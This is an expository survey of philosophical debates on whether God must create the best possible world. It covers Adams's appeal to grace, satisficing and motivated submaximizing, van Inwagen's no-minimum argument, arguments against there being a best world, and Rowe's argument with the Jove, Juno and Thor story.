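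Adams can avoid the dilemma because his definition of grace requires only that God's love not depend on merit, not that the people he loves lack it. Parents can love a newborn this way without knowing how the child will behave. Gale anticipates this reply and says it confuses the grace that saves sinners with the grace involved in creating people. But Adams was writing about creation. Gale gives good reasons why grace alone cannot explain moral evil, though Adams had said he was not offering a complete theodicy.

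### Is a creator without defects good enough?

In *A morally unsurpassable God must create the best* (2004), Erik Wielenberg argues that grace does not solve the problem even if God has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wielenberg thinks that a God who chose a lesser world would lack another virtue, the disposition to pursue things in proportion to their value. A librarian who is gracious to everyone might still, in a fire, save a pleasant novel and leave behind the only copy of a masterpiece that she could have saved just as easily. Her kindness to people would not make up for her failure to care enough about the masterpiece.

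Vitale's reply, which draws on Adams's later work, is probably the best. People and relationships are not like mortgages, which a buyer should compare to get the best value. Vitale says he would have no interest in exchanging his son for a genetically enhanced baby. A husband who promises to stay with his wife "for better or for worse" accepts that his life might go worse with her than with someone else. If love like this is part of being perfectly good, a perfectly good being does not always pursue things in proportion to their value.

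William Rowe objects that a being may do nothing wrong and still not be as good as possible, and this objection still applies even if the being has no defects. Suppose two creators are equally gracious and neither wrongs anyone, but one makes the best possible world and the other makes a lesser one. Adams has to say that the first is no better than the second. Rowe thinks a creator who makes a better world is a better being, and he later built a full argument against God's existence on this idea.

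The disagreement is about whether a world's greater value gives a creator a reason to choose it even if nobody in the lesser world would gain. In our example, Cora and Dan would gain nothing if God made Ann and Ben instead. But Ann and Ben would have had much happier lives, and it seems strange that a perfectly good being would see no reason in that to prefer their world. Adams could accept that there is such a reason and say that God may still act on another one, such as his desire to love Cora and Dan. Adams makes a strong case that God would not wrong anyone, but a weaker case that such a God could not be better, because the latter depends on what that other reason is.

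### Vitale's theodicy

Vitale tries to turn Adams's ideas into a full account of why God permits evil, including evils so terrible that a victim's life may seem not worth living. His main claims are that the people who exist could not have existed without God's policy of allowing evil and suffering, that God offers each of them a life that is a great good on the whole, and that God creates and sustains the universe out of a desire to love these people.

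Leibniz had used a similar idea in an early work, comparing people who resent God for permitting the sin of Adam and Eve to a half-noble son who is angry with his father for marrying beneath him. If the father had married someone else, this son would not have been born. Leibniz thought that any change would have produced different people. Vitale relies on a weaker assumption, that nobody could have come from a different egg and sperm. Small changes in the movement of people and things build up and affect who meets whom and when they conceive. So if history had contained far fewer evils, other people would exist in our place.

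Mark Wynn objects that God could have used miracles to bring the right eggs and sperm together, generation after generation, without the evils. Vitale answers that men start producing sperm only years after birth, from matter that depends on their surroundings, so different surroundings in a world without evil would have led to different sperm. This reply seems weak, since an almighty God could presumably have supplied the same atoms in a safer place.

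Vitale recognizes that evils that happen to people after conception raise a further problem. Keller existed before her fever, so she could have existed without it. Vitale and Adams answer that God's general policy of allowing evil has made it possible for each of us to exist, and that it would be unfair to ask God to end the policy just when it starts to hurt us. Most people also come to value a life that their misfortunes have shaped. Someone who suffered a disaster ten years ago may now have friends and work they would not give up, even if they think the life they had planned would have been better. Vitale adds that if we live for ever, the evils of this life will eventually be so far in the past that we will no longer have reason to wish for a life without them.

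These considerations may console an adult who has had time to build a new life. They are less convincing in the case of a child who dies in pain, unless the child receives in the next life what was missing from this one. Vitale's theodicy therefore depends on life after death, as he says. He speaks of God *offering* everyone a great life, which some may refuse, but he allows readers who think an offer is not enough to say that God guarantees everyone such a life.

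Vitale argues that a God who accepted every evil for the sake of the people he wanted could still regret those evils. Vitale's own grandparents, like Grover's, probably met only because of the First World War. He is glad that his parents exist, and he can still regret that their existence depended on a war. He also rejects the comparison between God and a generation that uses up the earth's resources and so brings into existence people who are worse off than others would have been. He thinks such a generation acts selfishly and has no idea whom it is creating, whereas God acts out of a desire to love particular people. Vitale also argues that anyone who condemns God for creating our world has even more reason to condemn people for having children.

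All these replies rely on God's desire to love us in particular, and it is hard to explain why he would have it. Vitale's refusal to exchange his son makes sense because he already has a son, but God has nobody before creation. Kraay (2021), in *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?*, doubts that anyone can have a special relationship with people who do not exist. He notes that Adams himself denies that God can have obligations to merely possible creatures. Vitale says that God does not love us before we exist but only desires to love us. Kraay's other objection applies to this desire too. Believers often hold that a perfect being loves everyone equally. If that includes everyone God could create, he had as much reason to want Ann and Ben as to want us, and they would have suffered less.

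## Settling for good enough: satisficing and motivated submaximizing

Adams's God knows of a better world and makes a lesser one that is good enough. Several philosophers call this satisficing and doubt that a perfectly good being could do it. Others reply that this God would be engaged in motivated submaximizing, which is much easier to defend.

### Stopping a search and turning down something better

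Economists traditionally assumed an "economic man" who knows nearly everything relevant to his choice and can calculate which option he would most prefer. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) proposed a more realistic model, in which people can't compare every possible outcome, so they divide outcomes roughly into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and take a satisfactory one. A woman selling her house, for example, may decide to accept the first offer of at least $300,000, because waiting costs her money and she doesn't know whether a better offer will come.

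Simon's rule is for deciding when to stop searching, and philosophers generally agree that following it can be sensible. But it can't explain why God would make a lesser world. Kraay (2013) points out in *Can God Satisfice?* that Simon designed the rule for agents with limited knowledge and power, and God has neither limitation.

Now suppose the seller has two firm offers on identical terms, one of $300,000 and one of $320,000. If she takes the lower one, she isn't saving herself a search. Tucker, in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, calls a situation like hers transparent, meaning that she knows exactly what her options are and how they rank. On his definition, someone satisfices in a transparent situation if two things are true:

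1. She aims, purely for its own sake, at some amount of a good that is less than she could get.
2. She takes a less than best option because she knows that it gives her at least that amount.

The seller satisfices if she takes the lower offer because $300,000 is all she wants, but not if she takes it to annoy her mother. Someone who eats a small lunch to feel better all afternoon isn't satisficing either, because she wants less pleasure now only as a means to more pleasure overall.

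### How good is good enough?

An absolute threshold is a fixed amount, such as 50 units of value. A relative threshold depends on the best available option and might be 90 per cent of its value. A mixed threshold requires an option to pass both tests. If the best option is worth 100, an option worth 92 meets all three thresholds, while an option worth 60 meets only the absolute one. The table gives the lowest value that counts as good enough under each threshold, for best options of decreasing value.

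| Value of the best option | Absolute (50) | Relative (90 per cent) | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| 52 | 50 | 46.8 | 50 |
| 40 | nothing passes | 36 | nothing passes |

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka explains what absolute and relative thresholds imply for morality. On the absolute view, if people are below the threshold and will stay below it whatever we do, we must do everything we can for them. Once they are above it, we don't have to do anything more. On the relative view, we must always make some reasonable share of the improvement we could.

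Hurka rejects the relative view for happiness because it would allow someone who could end a person's agony without sacrifice to relieve only part of it. The objection is especially serious in God's case, since God could always relieve the rest without sacrifice. Hurka finds the absolute view attractive for happiness, since we have no duty to make contented people ecstatic, but he doesn't find it plausible for achievement. A Bach or an Einstein could reach any ordinary threshold with little effort, but Hurka thinks they would still have a duty to develop their talents as far as possible.

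If Hurka is right, whether God may settle for good enough depends partly on what makes a world good. A God who cared only about his creatures' happiness might stop once they were all content. Leibniz's God also values order and variety, and it is harder to say how much of those would be enough.

### Slote's case for satisficing and Bradley's objection

The philosopher Michael Slote made the best-known case for satisficing in the 1980s. He imagines someone who isn't hungry after a good lunch. She would enjoy a free chocolate bar but turns it down because she is fine as she is. Slote sees nothing irrational in this, and thinks people who habitually seek the most they can get lack spontaneity and self-sufficiency.

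Slote applies the same idea to morality. Consequentialists judge acts by how good their outcomes are, and most say we must always bring about the best outcome. Slote's version requires only a good enough one. A bystander, for instance, would have no duty to fetch the contented person a chocolate bar. This makes morality less demanding and lets people do more than their duty, which they could not do if duty always required the best.

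Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulates several versions of satisficing consequentialism and argues that they all permit people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose a village's well-being stands at 60 and a delivery of free medicine will raise it to 80 tomorrow. A man can destroy the medicine by pressing a button, but he would gain nothing by doing so. If the threshold is an absolute 50, the village will be well enough off either way, so he may press the button. If the threshold is 90 per cent of the best available outcome, the village must reach at least 72, so he must not destroy all the medicine, but he may destroy enough to leave the village at 73.

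Most of us would say he acts wrongly in both cases. He can't complain that morality asks too much of him, because he only has to leave the button alone.

Some satisficers have tried to avoid this result by considering what the agent would have to sacrifice, but Bradley argues that these attempts fail. Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* (2019) instead limits how much willpower morality can demand and requires people to do as much good as they can for the effort they make. On this view, the man must not press the button. Slater is not persuaded, as he explains in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*. But even if Chappell's proposal works for people, it would not excuse God, who needs no willpower to make a better world.

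### Aiming at the best and taking less

Tucker thinks that most arguments for satisficing really support something else, which he calls motivated submaximizing. Someone does this in a transparent situation if:

1. She aims at getting as much of some good as she can.
2. She takes a less than best option because of some countervailing consideration.

In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker explains that a countervailing consideration must count against choosing the best option and must be independent of how much of the good each option contains.

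- A father chooses a plan that is best for his family over one that would do more good overall. He would like everyone to be as well off as possible, but he has a special relationship with his family. He is a motivated submaximizer.
- A woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday and then learns that she could do slightly more good at a food bank. She wants to do as much good as she can, but she keeps her promise. She is a motivated submaximizer too.
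- A man could have 9,000,001 units of well-being and takes 9,000,000. He has nothing against the extra unit, but 9,000,000 is all he was aiming at. He satisfices.

The woman who turns down the chocolate is harder to classify. Tucker at first counted Slote as a defender of satisficing but later changed his mind. Slote says that we always have some reason to take the better option, but that not needing it can be a separate reason to decline. If the woman declines because she doesn't need the chocolate, she is closer to the father than to the man with 9,000,000 units.

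Most philosophers accept that motivated submaximizing can be right. Tucker believes that nobody has yet given a good argument for satisficing in his strict sense, but he also thinks that the main objections to it fail. He defends satisficing by distinguishing reasons that *require* a choice from reasons that only *justify* it. The pain of an operation requires me to avoid it unless something outweighs the pain, such as the need to save my life. The pleasure of a snack may justify eating it without requiring me to. Tucker suggests that a better option's extra value requires us to choose it only when the alternative is not good enough. If the alternative is good enough, the extra value only justifies choosing the better option. The man who takes 9,000,000 units also has a reason for his choice, namely the units he gets.

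This is plausible when people are deciding about their own well-being, the kind of case Tucker uses to develop the idea. It is less plausible for the village. The 60 units of well-being the villagers already have can hardly justify destroying their medicine, since they would have kept those units anyway. Someone who makes a world also decides mostly about the well-being of others. In *Full Goodness and Divine Satisficing*, Tucker (2021) returns to whether God's ethics could have this structure, and he admits at the start that no one expects it to.

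### Does Adams's God satisfice?

Kraay (2013) reads Adams as saying that God may satisfice, just as a man may breed goldfish when he could have bred dogs. Kraay objects that philosophers don't even agree that *people* may satisfice. Slote's reasons for satisficing also don't apply to God. It would not be moderation for God to choose a much worse world when he could choose a better one without giving anything up, and he would not lack spontaneity if he chose the best.

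Kraay adds that showing that God is permitted to make a lesser world would not be enough, because God is supposed to be unsurpassable. Rowe had made the same point against Adams.

Tucker replied in 2016 that Adams doesn't need satisficing. He points to Adams's suggestion that God might make some creatures less happy because he wants to create and love a certain group. Adams can therefore say that God engages in motivated submaximizing, aiming to make the world as good as possible and each creature as happy as possible but accepting less because of his love for particular people.

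Tucker's reading fits this suggestion well. In his 2021 reply, Kraay objects that Tucker's definition makes the point too easy to establish, because none of the accounts Kraay had discussed said that a satisficer must aim *only* at the good enough. That part of the dispute is about how to define satisficing. Kraay's more important point is that even if people may take less than the best for a good reason, it doesn't follow that God may. A consideration is countervailing only if it justifies the choice, and in God's case the choice would also have to be consistent with his being perfectly good and rational.

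Tucker anticipated Kraay's objection that God can't have a special relationship with people who don't exist yet. A woman may save money for children she doesn't yet have, and may favour them over strangers' children. But she has a reason to favour whichever children turn out to be hers, and everyone God could create would be his. Kraay makes a similar point about causes. Parents help bring only their own children into existence, and perhaps that is why they may favour them, but God would create everyone in whichever world he chose.

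Perhaps God prefers some possible people to others for no further reason. Kraay agrees that human beings can act rationally on such preferences. Kraay himself might prefer a trashy novel to Flaubert, but no one assumes he chooses novels perfectly. He doubts that a perfectly rational being would have unexplained preferences, or would let them outweigh its reasons to choose the best.

Kraay's last objection is that God's relationship with the people in a lesser world must be special enough to justify choosing that world, but not so valuable that it makes the world the best. This seems less serious than his other objections, because a reason can justify a choice without improving the outcome. The woman who keeps her promise may be right to do so even if breaking it would do slightly more good, and Tucker says something similar about favouring one's family. Kraay's strongest objection is that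 God would have no reason to prefer the people in a lesser world.

### Van Inwagen and the least amount of evil

The Kraay–Tucker dispute also concerns a well-known reply to the problem of evil. An evil is gratuitous if God, supposing he exists, knows he could prevent it in a way that would make the world better overall. Believers and atheists mostly agree that God would not permit any gratuitous evil. Peter van Inwagen disagrees. He supposes that God has some good purpose he cannot achieve without evil, and suggests that for any amount of evil that would serve this purpose, a smaller amount would serve it equally well. In that case, God has to permit more evil than he needs, whatever amount he chooses, and we can't blame him for it.

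Van Inwagen compares God to a legislature that wants to deter armed assault. If ten years in prison is an effective deterrent, so is ten years minus a day. No sentence is the shortest that works, so the legislature has to choose one arbitrarily. In another example, a thousand children will die without medicine. If doctors divide the supply equally, every dose will be too small and all of them will die, so the doctors have to treat only some. If there is no exact number at which one more patient would make the doses too weak, the doctors must stop at some number even though they could have treated one more child.

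An obvious objection is that if God can always make do with less evil, he can make do with none. Kraay replies that van Inwagen means only that there is no smallest sufficient amount *above zero*. One unit of pain might be enough, and so might a half, a quarter and so on, but zero would be too little. This reply works for the intensity of pain, which God could halve for ever, but less well for the number of evils. If a thousand evils are enough and we remove them one at a time, we must eventually reach the smallest number that is enough, unless "enough" is too vague for there to be an exact answer.

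Kraay thinks that van Inwagen's God satisfices, and Dragos (2012), in *The No-Minimum argument, satisficing, and no-best-world*, also finds satisficing implicit in van Inwagen's argument. Tucker disagrees. If God's purpose needs some evil and less evil is always better, then every world in which God achieves the purpose is worse than some other such world. God can aim for the best and still have to choose something less, because none of these worlds is best. Tucker seems right that this isn't satisficing, since van Inwagen's God need not be content with any particular amount of evil. Whether a perfect being could make such a choice is a further question, and Rowe's argument from worlds that can always be bettered depends on the answer.

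Van Inwagen's argument also excuses only small differences in how much evil God permits. If God's purposes allowed 40,000 people to die in the Lisbon earthquake, perhaps 39,999 deaths would have served them just as well, and God had to draw the line somewhere. But this does not explain why he allowed 40,000 deaths rather than 400. Kraay reports that the most common response to van Inwagen makes a similar point, that even if God had to draw an arbitrary line, the world contains far more evil than we would expect him to permit.

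### What could hold back an almighty creator?

The doctors can't treat every child because they don't have enough medicine, but God could always make more.

But unlimited power does not make wrong acts right. Suppose God could bring about the best world only by betraying an innocent person. A perfectly good being might refuse. Tucker counts such moral limits among the considerations that can justify taking less than the best, though he doesn't use them to defend Adams. They would not help Adams much, because even if God may not make certain worlds, he might still have to make the best of the others.

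Promises could bind God too, but he makes none to his creatures before he creates them. A being that foresaw everything could also avoid making a promise that would later prevent it from doing what was best.

Love for particular people is a more promising reason, but God may have that reason only once those people exist, in which case it can't explain why he made Cora and Dan rather than the happier Ann and Ben. Adams could say that God wanted people to love and didn't need a special reason to choose these two. But if God had no more reason to love Cora and Dan than to love Ann and Ben, the greater happiness of Ann and Ben would seem to be reason enough to create them instead.

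## Whether there is a best possible world

The world with Ann and Ben was best only because we stipulated it. If God added a third, equally happy person, and then a fourth, most people would say the world had improved each time. Adams himself asked why there couldn't be, for every possible world, a better one.

### Better worlds without end

In his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae* (I.25.6), Thomas Aquinas asks whether God can make better things than he does. He answers that God cannot improve a thing's essence, just as he cannot make the number four larger, because a larger number would not be four. But God can make a man wiser or more virtuous, and he can always make something else better than any given thing he has made. Aquinas thinks the things that now exist could not form a better universe, because God has given them the most fitting order. Improving one of them would spoil the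 proportion, as overtightening one string spoils the harmony of a harp. But God could make a better universe by making other things or adding to those he has made.

Recent philosophers who doubt that there is a best possible world usually argue from the number of happy creatures. Alvin Plantinga suggests that there may be no best world, just as there is no greatest prime number, because for any world, another might contain more happy people. Richard Swinburne argues more confidently, in a passage Grover quotes in *Mere addition and the best of all possible worlds*, that if each creature's enjoyment of the world is valuable, a few more such creatures would make the world more valuable. He adds that God could put them far enough away not to disturb anyone. According to Strickland (2005), in *Determining the Best of All Possible Worlds*, arguments of this kind persuaded so many philosophers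 that they largely stopped discussing optimism.

George Schlesinger argues from the quality of lives instead. He thinks the desirability of a creature's condition depends on what kind of creature it is and how far its wants are satisfied. A contented human may be better off than a contented dog, and a contented being with greater capacities than ours may be better off still. He sees no limit to how desirable a creature's condition could be, so God could not give any creature the greatest possible happiness. But he allows that some world may be best in other respects. Kraay and colleagues report Anders Kraal's objection that happiness may have an upper limit and that the best world may not contain humans.

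Swinburne can allow that one creature's happiness has a limit, and Schlesinger doesn't have to say that more creatures are better. But both need a world's value to rise with the good they describe, and whether it does depends on how one adds up value.

### Four ways to count happy people

The table compares worlds that differ only in how many people they contain, where everyone has a welfare of 10. In the "halving" column, each extra person counts half as much as the one before. In the last column, the second person counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, the fourth a quarter as much, and so on.

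| People | Total | Average | Halving | A half, a third, a quarter... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 19.98 | 29.3 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | just under 20 | 74.9 |

If everyone has a welfare of 10 and worlds differ only in how many people they contain, total welfare has no maximum, because another person always adds 10. On the average view, all these worlds tie. But if Schlesinger is right that welfare has no upper limit, there is still no best world on the average view, because everyone's welfare could rise to 11, then 12, and so on.

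The halving measure has a ceiling of 20. With *n* people, a world falls short of it by 20 divided by 2 to the power *n*. Each extra person halves the shortfall but never removes it, so there is no best world, just as there is none in the series worth 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. In the last column, each extra person also counts for less, but the values have no ceiling and will pass any number if there are enough people.

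A ceiling on value gives a best world only if some world reaches it. If only the first ten people counted, every world with ten or more people would be worth 100, and no world would be better. Under the halving measure, a world with infinitely many people would also reach the ceiling, because the endless series 10, 5, 2.5 and so on adds up to exactly 20. Whether there is a best world may therefore depend on whether such a world is possible.

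Strickland objects that defenders of the argument from addition look at only one good. Even if that good has no maximum, a combination of goods may have one. Suppose each person adds 10 to a world's value, but *n* people subtract *n* squared from it by making the world less orderly and simple. Four people give a value of 24, five give 25, and six give 24, so the best world has five people. Swinburne's distant creatures don't get in each other's way, but they might still make the world as a whole less simple. Strickland concludes that it is an open question whether there is a best possible world.

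### The price of adding lives

Grover thinks that the argument from addition has an unwelcome consequence, which he takes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit calls it mere addition when extra people exist who have lives worth living, affect no one else, and whose existence involves no social injustice. Swinburne's distant creatures fit this description. Parfit compares outcomes like these, with invented numbers for welfare:

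- In A, 10 billion people have a welfare of 100.
- In A+, the same people exist, and another 10 billion far away have a welfare of 40.
- In B, 20 billion people have a welfare of 80.

If every worthwhile life makes a world better, A+ is better than A. B seems better than A+, because everyone in B is equally well off, and the worse-off half has 40 more each while the better-off half has only 20 less. So B is better than A. The same reasoning leads from B to C, with 40 billion people at 60, and eventually to Z, where a vast number of people have lives barely worth living. Parfit calls the claim that Z is better than A the Repugnant Conclusion.

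God could instead create a world with as many people as Z, whose lives are as good as those in A. Grover replies that Z would still be better than A. Some people dismiss the choice between A and Z because nobody could face it in practice. Grover is inclined to agree with Parfit that this is not a good enough answer, and he points out that it doesn't apply to God anyway, because an almighty God could make either world.

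One way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to say that lives below a certain quality add nothing to a world's value, even if they are good for the people who live them. Grover doubts that believers could be comfortable with this. If the threshold is high, many actual lives don't make the world any better, and if it is low, the reasoning still leads to a world only slightly better than Z.

Another way is to let each extra life add less value than the one before, with a ceiling on the total. Grover objects that a worthwhile life is good in itself, so its value should not depend on how many other people there are. A ceiling also causes trouble if the badness of miserable lives has no similar limit. Suppose that good lives can add at most 20 to a world's value, and that each life not worth living subtracts 1. A world of 1,000 people, 10 of them miserable, is worth about 10. A world of a million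 people, 1,000 of them miserable, is worth about −980, although only 0.1 per cent of its people are miserable, compared with 1 per cent in the smaller world.

Grover finds the Repugnant Conclusion hard to accept, but he can't find the flaw in the argument from addition. However, someone who only wants to show that there is no best world can assume less than Swinburne does. They need only assume that a world improves when God adds a person as happy as the happiest people already in it. This principle implies that a world with 11 billion people at 100 is better than A, but not that A+ is better than A.

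Even this principle depends on the assumption that more of a good thing improves the whole. Leibniz would have disagreed, because he thought that multiplying the same thing was superfluous, like having a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil in one's library. One can reply that people differ from copies of a book because each has a life of their own to enjoy. One can also suppose that new kinds of creatures are added, rather than more of the same kind. Climenhaga (2018) points out in *Infinite Value and the Best of All Possible Worlds* that Aquinas thought God made many kinds because no single creature could represent his goodness adequately. If there is no last possible kind, variety may have no maximum. But Leibniz also valued order, and he could say that at some point adding new kinds would make the world worse by reducing its order more than it improved the world by increasing its variety.

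*God and the Best* (Langtry 1996) concludes that the available arguments don't settle whether some world is unsurpassed. This is a fair assessment of the argument from addition, which is strong only if one thinks a world's value depends mainly on the good of the individuals in it.

### Would God have created nothing?

Leibniz also had a direct argument that there must be a best world.

1. God does nothing without a sufficient reason.
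2. If every world had a better one, God would have no sufficient reason to choose any particular world.
3. So if there were no best world, God would have created nothing.
4. But God did create a world. So there is a best one.

Leibniz says that if there were no best possible world, God would be like someone who decides to make a sphere of matter but has no reason to make it any particular size.

Adams replies in a footnote that creating nothing is also an option, and surely a less excellent one than some of the worlds God could have made. If the worlds are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, and creating nothing is worth 0, then a God who creates nothing to avoid a lesser choice has made the worst choice available.

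Leibniz could answer that he was concerned with reasons, not with how much God would lose. If God has no reason to choose the world worth 7 over the one worth 8, he cannot choose it. But he also has no sufficient reason to create nothing, which is worth 0, since every world on the list is better. By Leibniz's principle, God could neither create a world nor refrain from creating one. Leibniz might take this to show that an endless series of better worlds is impossible, but the argument will persuade only people who already accept his God and his principle. Others can say that God had a good reason to make some world but no further reason to make this one rather than the next. William Rowe's argument from worlds that can always be improved on concerns whether a perfect being could choose that way.

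### Adding to infinity

Leibniz grants that any creature can be surpassed but denies that the universe can be, because it lasts for ever and contains infinitely many creatures in even the smallest particle of matter. Grover suggests that a world this full might have no room for mere addition. He illustrates this with Hilbert's hotel, an imaginary hotel with infinitely many rooms, all occupied. The manager can still take new guests by moving each current guest to the room with double their room number, which frees all the odd-numbered rooms. But the old guests have to move, so the new ones affect them and this isn't mere addition. Grover says he doesn't know whether the idea of such a full world makes sense. Even if it does, a full world would be best only in the number of its lives, and God might still improve their quality.

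Climenhaga argues that God could not improve an endless world by adding people or reducing suffering. He assumes that, if God exists, God will never stop creating people, and that everyone will eventually become morally perfect and enjoy full communion with God for ever. He thinks critics who say God should have made more people or less suffering ought to accept these assumptions, since a God with those aims would act this way. The world would then contain infinitely many lives, each of infinite value. Climenhaga concludes that no world is better than ours, though others may be equal to it or incomparable with it.

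Climenhaga's opponents might say that God could still have added people. In the usual mathematical sense, one more person would not make an infinite population larger. The list 0, 2, 4, 6, ... has no more members than the list 2, 4, 6, 8, ..., because one can pair 0 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on without end. But a world with all the same people and one more might still be better. Climenhaga replies that if God is free, there may be no settled list of everyone he will ever create, and so no definite population to add to. God may also create every possible person, leaving nobody to add.

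Climenhaga also thinks God could not have made the world better by reducing suffering, because each life is already infinitely good and a milder toothache would not make it better as a whole. A critic might add up value day by day instead, but Climenhaga has a counterexample. In one world, God creates one person a day, who lives for that day and enjoys 1 unit of happiness. In another, he creates the same people at twice the rate, so each day contains 2 units. Nobody is better off in the second world, and it does not seem better overall.

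This example is convincing, but Climenhaga's treatment of suffering depends heavily on the arithmetic of infinity, in which adding or subtracting a finite amount makes no difference to an infinite total. Bostrom points out in *Infinite ethics* that if the universe already contains infinite value, a theory that simply adds up value implies that it doesn't matter whether we cause or prevent another holocaust. He thinks we should reject any theory with this implication. Similarly, according to the abstract of *God, Evil, and Infinite Value*, if God's own infinite value counts toward the value of every world, all worlds are equally good, however much evil they contain.

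Climenhaga relies on more than total value. He argues that preventing an evil would change how God later reconciles the people involved to himself and to each other. The worlds with and without the evil would therefore differ in infinitely many ways, and we would have no principle for comparing them.

Rubio (2019), in *In Defense of No Best World*, compares two worlds by subtracting each person's welfare in one from their welfare in the other and adding up the differences. Anyone missing from a world counts as 0 there. If infinitely many people each have a welfare of 10 and God adds Raul, who also has 10, every difference is 0 except Raul's, so the world with Raul is better by 10. If God leaves Raul out and creates Lora and Terrence instead, each with 10, that world is better than the one with Raul by another 10. For lives of infinite value, Rubio uses surreal numbers, a system in which an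 infinite number plus 1 is larger than the number itself.

Rubio also denies that God could have created every possible person. For any infinite number, however large, there could be a world with more people than that, so no world contains them all.

Rubio's example of increased pleasure is a boy called Clarence, who eats a mediocre strawberry on his first birthday. In another world, it tastes as good as the best strawberries. Clarence soon forgets it, it doesn't affect what he does later, and everything else is the same. Rubio's method ranks the second world higher, as common sense does. Climenhaga could insist that even this small change would have endless consequences, but it is hard to see why it must have them.

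The method does not rank every pair of infinite worlds. Suppose people in one world have welfare of 20, 10, 20, 10 and so on, and the same people in another have 10, 20, 10, 20 and so on. The differences are +10, −10, +10, −10 and so on, so their running total keeps alternating between 10 and 0. *On infinite ethics* reports that proposals for ranking infinite outcomes tend either to leave many choices undecided or to conflict with plausible principles. But unranked pairs don't help the defender of a best world much, because a single better world is enough to show that a world is not the best.

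Rubio says he has answered Climenhaga but has not given a positive argument that no world is best. To give one, he would have to show that God can always add a good life, or a better strawberry, without losing something at least as valuable elsewhere. Leibniz would deny this, because he thought the slightest change in a world affects all the rest. But the burden of proof seems to be on Leibniz, who has to show that, for at least one world, every possible improvement brings a hidden loss.

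## William Rowe's argument from worlds that can always be bettered

Rowe thinks believers in God are in a worse position if no world is best, though some of them welcome the idea because nobody could then blame God for failing to make the best one. He relies on what he calls Principle B: if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, then a morally better being is possible.

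1. No possible being is morally better than a perfectly good one.
2. For every world that an almighty, all-knowing being could create, there is a better one it could create instead.
3. If such a being creates a world when it could have created a better one, a morally better being is possible. (Principle B)
4. So whichever world such a being creates, a morally better being is possible.
5. So no almighty, all-knowing and perfectly good being creates a world.

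Rowe holds that God could not avoid the problem by creating nothing, because making a good world is better than making none, so a God who made none could also be surpassed. An objector may say that Principle B then requires God both to create a world and not to create one. Rowe replies that this contradiction arises only if we assume that a perfectly good and almighty being exists, so we should drop that assumption and keep the principle.

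The argument has an atheistic conclusion but no premise about evil, so it would work just as well if our world contained no suffering. Kraay (2007), in *Divine Unsurpassability*, adds that arguments from evil can show at most that God does not exist, while this one is meant to show that a perfect God is impossible.

### From a better world to a better creator

Principle B moves directly from the value of a world to the goodness of its maker. Kraay (2005), in *Theistic Replies to the A Priori Argument for Atheism*, divides this inference into two familiar steps, from a better product to a better act and from a better act to a better agent. Each step holds only if other things are equal.

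Either step can fail for human beings. A surgeon whose patient dies may have operated as well as anyone could, and a kind man who is short with a stranger because he slept badly may be no worse a person than someone who slept well. An almighty being seems subject to neither bad luck nor tiredness, which is why Rowe finds Principle B so plausible in God's case.

Rowe supports his argument with an example in which an almighty being surveys an endless series of good worlds. World 1 contains a single moment of pleasure in some lower animal, and nothing bad. World 1,000 is much better, and world 1,000,000 is better still. The being creates world 1 and explains that nobody can blame it for this, since there was no best world to create. Rowe thinks it absurd to call this being perfectly good.

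He is surely right about that, but the example shows only that the lack of a best world does not excuse every choice. O'Connor suggests in his review of Rowe that perfect goodness may require a creator to make a very good world, even if setting a higher standard would not always make the creator better. Rowe needs the stronger claim that, however good a world the creator makes, a better creator is possible.

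Rowe also accuses believers of inconsistency. Many say God would have to make the best world if there were one, which sounds like Principle B, but they abandon the principle when there is no best world. Kraay finds this inconclusive, because intuitions about a finite list of options often fail when the list is endless.

### Jove, Juno and Thor

The best-known attack on Principle B is a story in *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder, 1994). An almighty and all-knowing being called Jove sees that, for every world he could make, he could make a better one. He sets aside the unacceptable worlds, such as those where somebody's life is not worth living or where some horror serves no greater good, and numbers the rest from 1 upward in order of increasing goodness. He then builds a device that picks a number at random, in this case 777, and produces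 the corresponding world.

The Howard-Snyders see no contradiction in adding that Jove is perfectly good. To show that he isn't, a critic would have to describe someone in Jove's position who acts differently and is morally better as a result. They consider three candidates.

A being who creates nothing is no better than Jove. There are strong reasons to prefer worlds full of worthwhile lives to a world that contains only their maker, and a perfectly loving being would want somebody to love.

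Juno builds an identical device, which picks world number 999. Her world is better than Jove's, but only by luck. Similarly, Mother Teresa would not have been a worse person if she had died sooner and cared for fewer people.

Thor uses no device. He creates world 888 because he notices that it is better than 777. His world alone can't make him better than Jove, since Juno's world is better than Thor's and she is only Jove's equal. Thor might be better because he insists on the better of two worlds, but a being who rejected every world that had a better one would reject 888 too and create nothing.

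The random device is odd because no ordinary probability gives every positive whole number the same chance. If each chance were above zero, they would add up to more than 1, and if each were zero, they would add up to zero. Yu (2014), in *The Creation of a Surpassable World*, reports an argument by Jeremy Gwiazda that Jove comes out ahead of Thor, since a number picked at random from all of them is almost certain to be larger than 888. But the story works without the device. The Howard-Snyders admit at the end that Jove could have picked world 777 arbitrarily, and they think this would not have reflected badly on him.

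Rowe agrees that Juno is no better than Jove, but in his version of the story, Thor considers worlds 1 to 800 not good enough to create as long as he can create a better one. Thor picks at random from the rest and gets world 888. Jove was willing to accept world 1. Rowe compares Thor to a shopper who thinks Gala apples taste much better than Jonathans and buys Jonathans only if the shop has nothing else. Rowe concludes that Thor is the better being because he has a higher standard than Jove. A creator who refused every world up to 8,000 would in turn be better than Thor.

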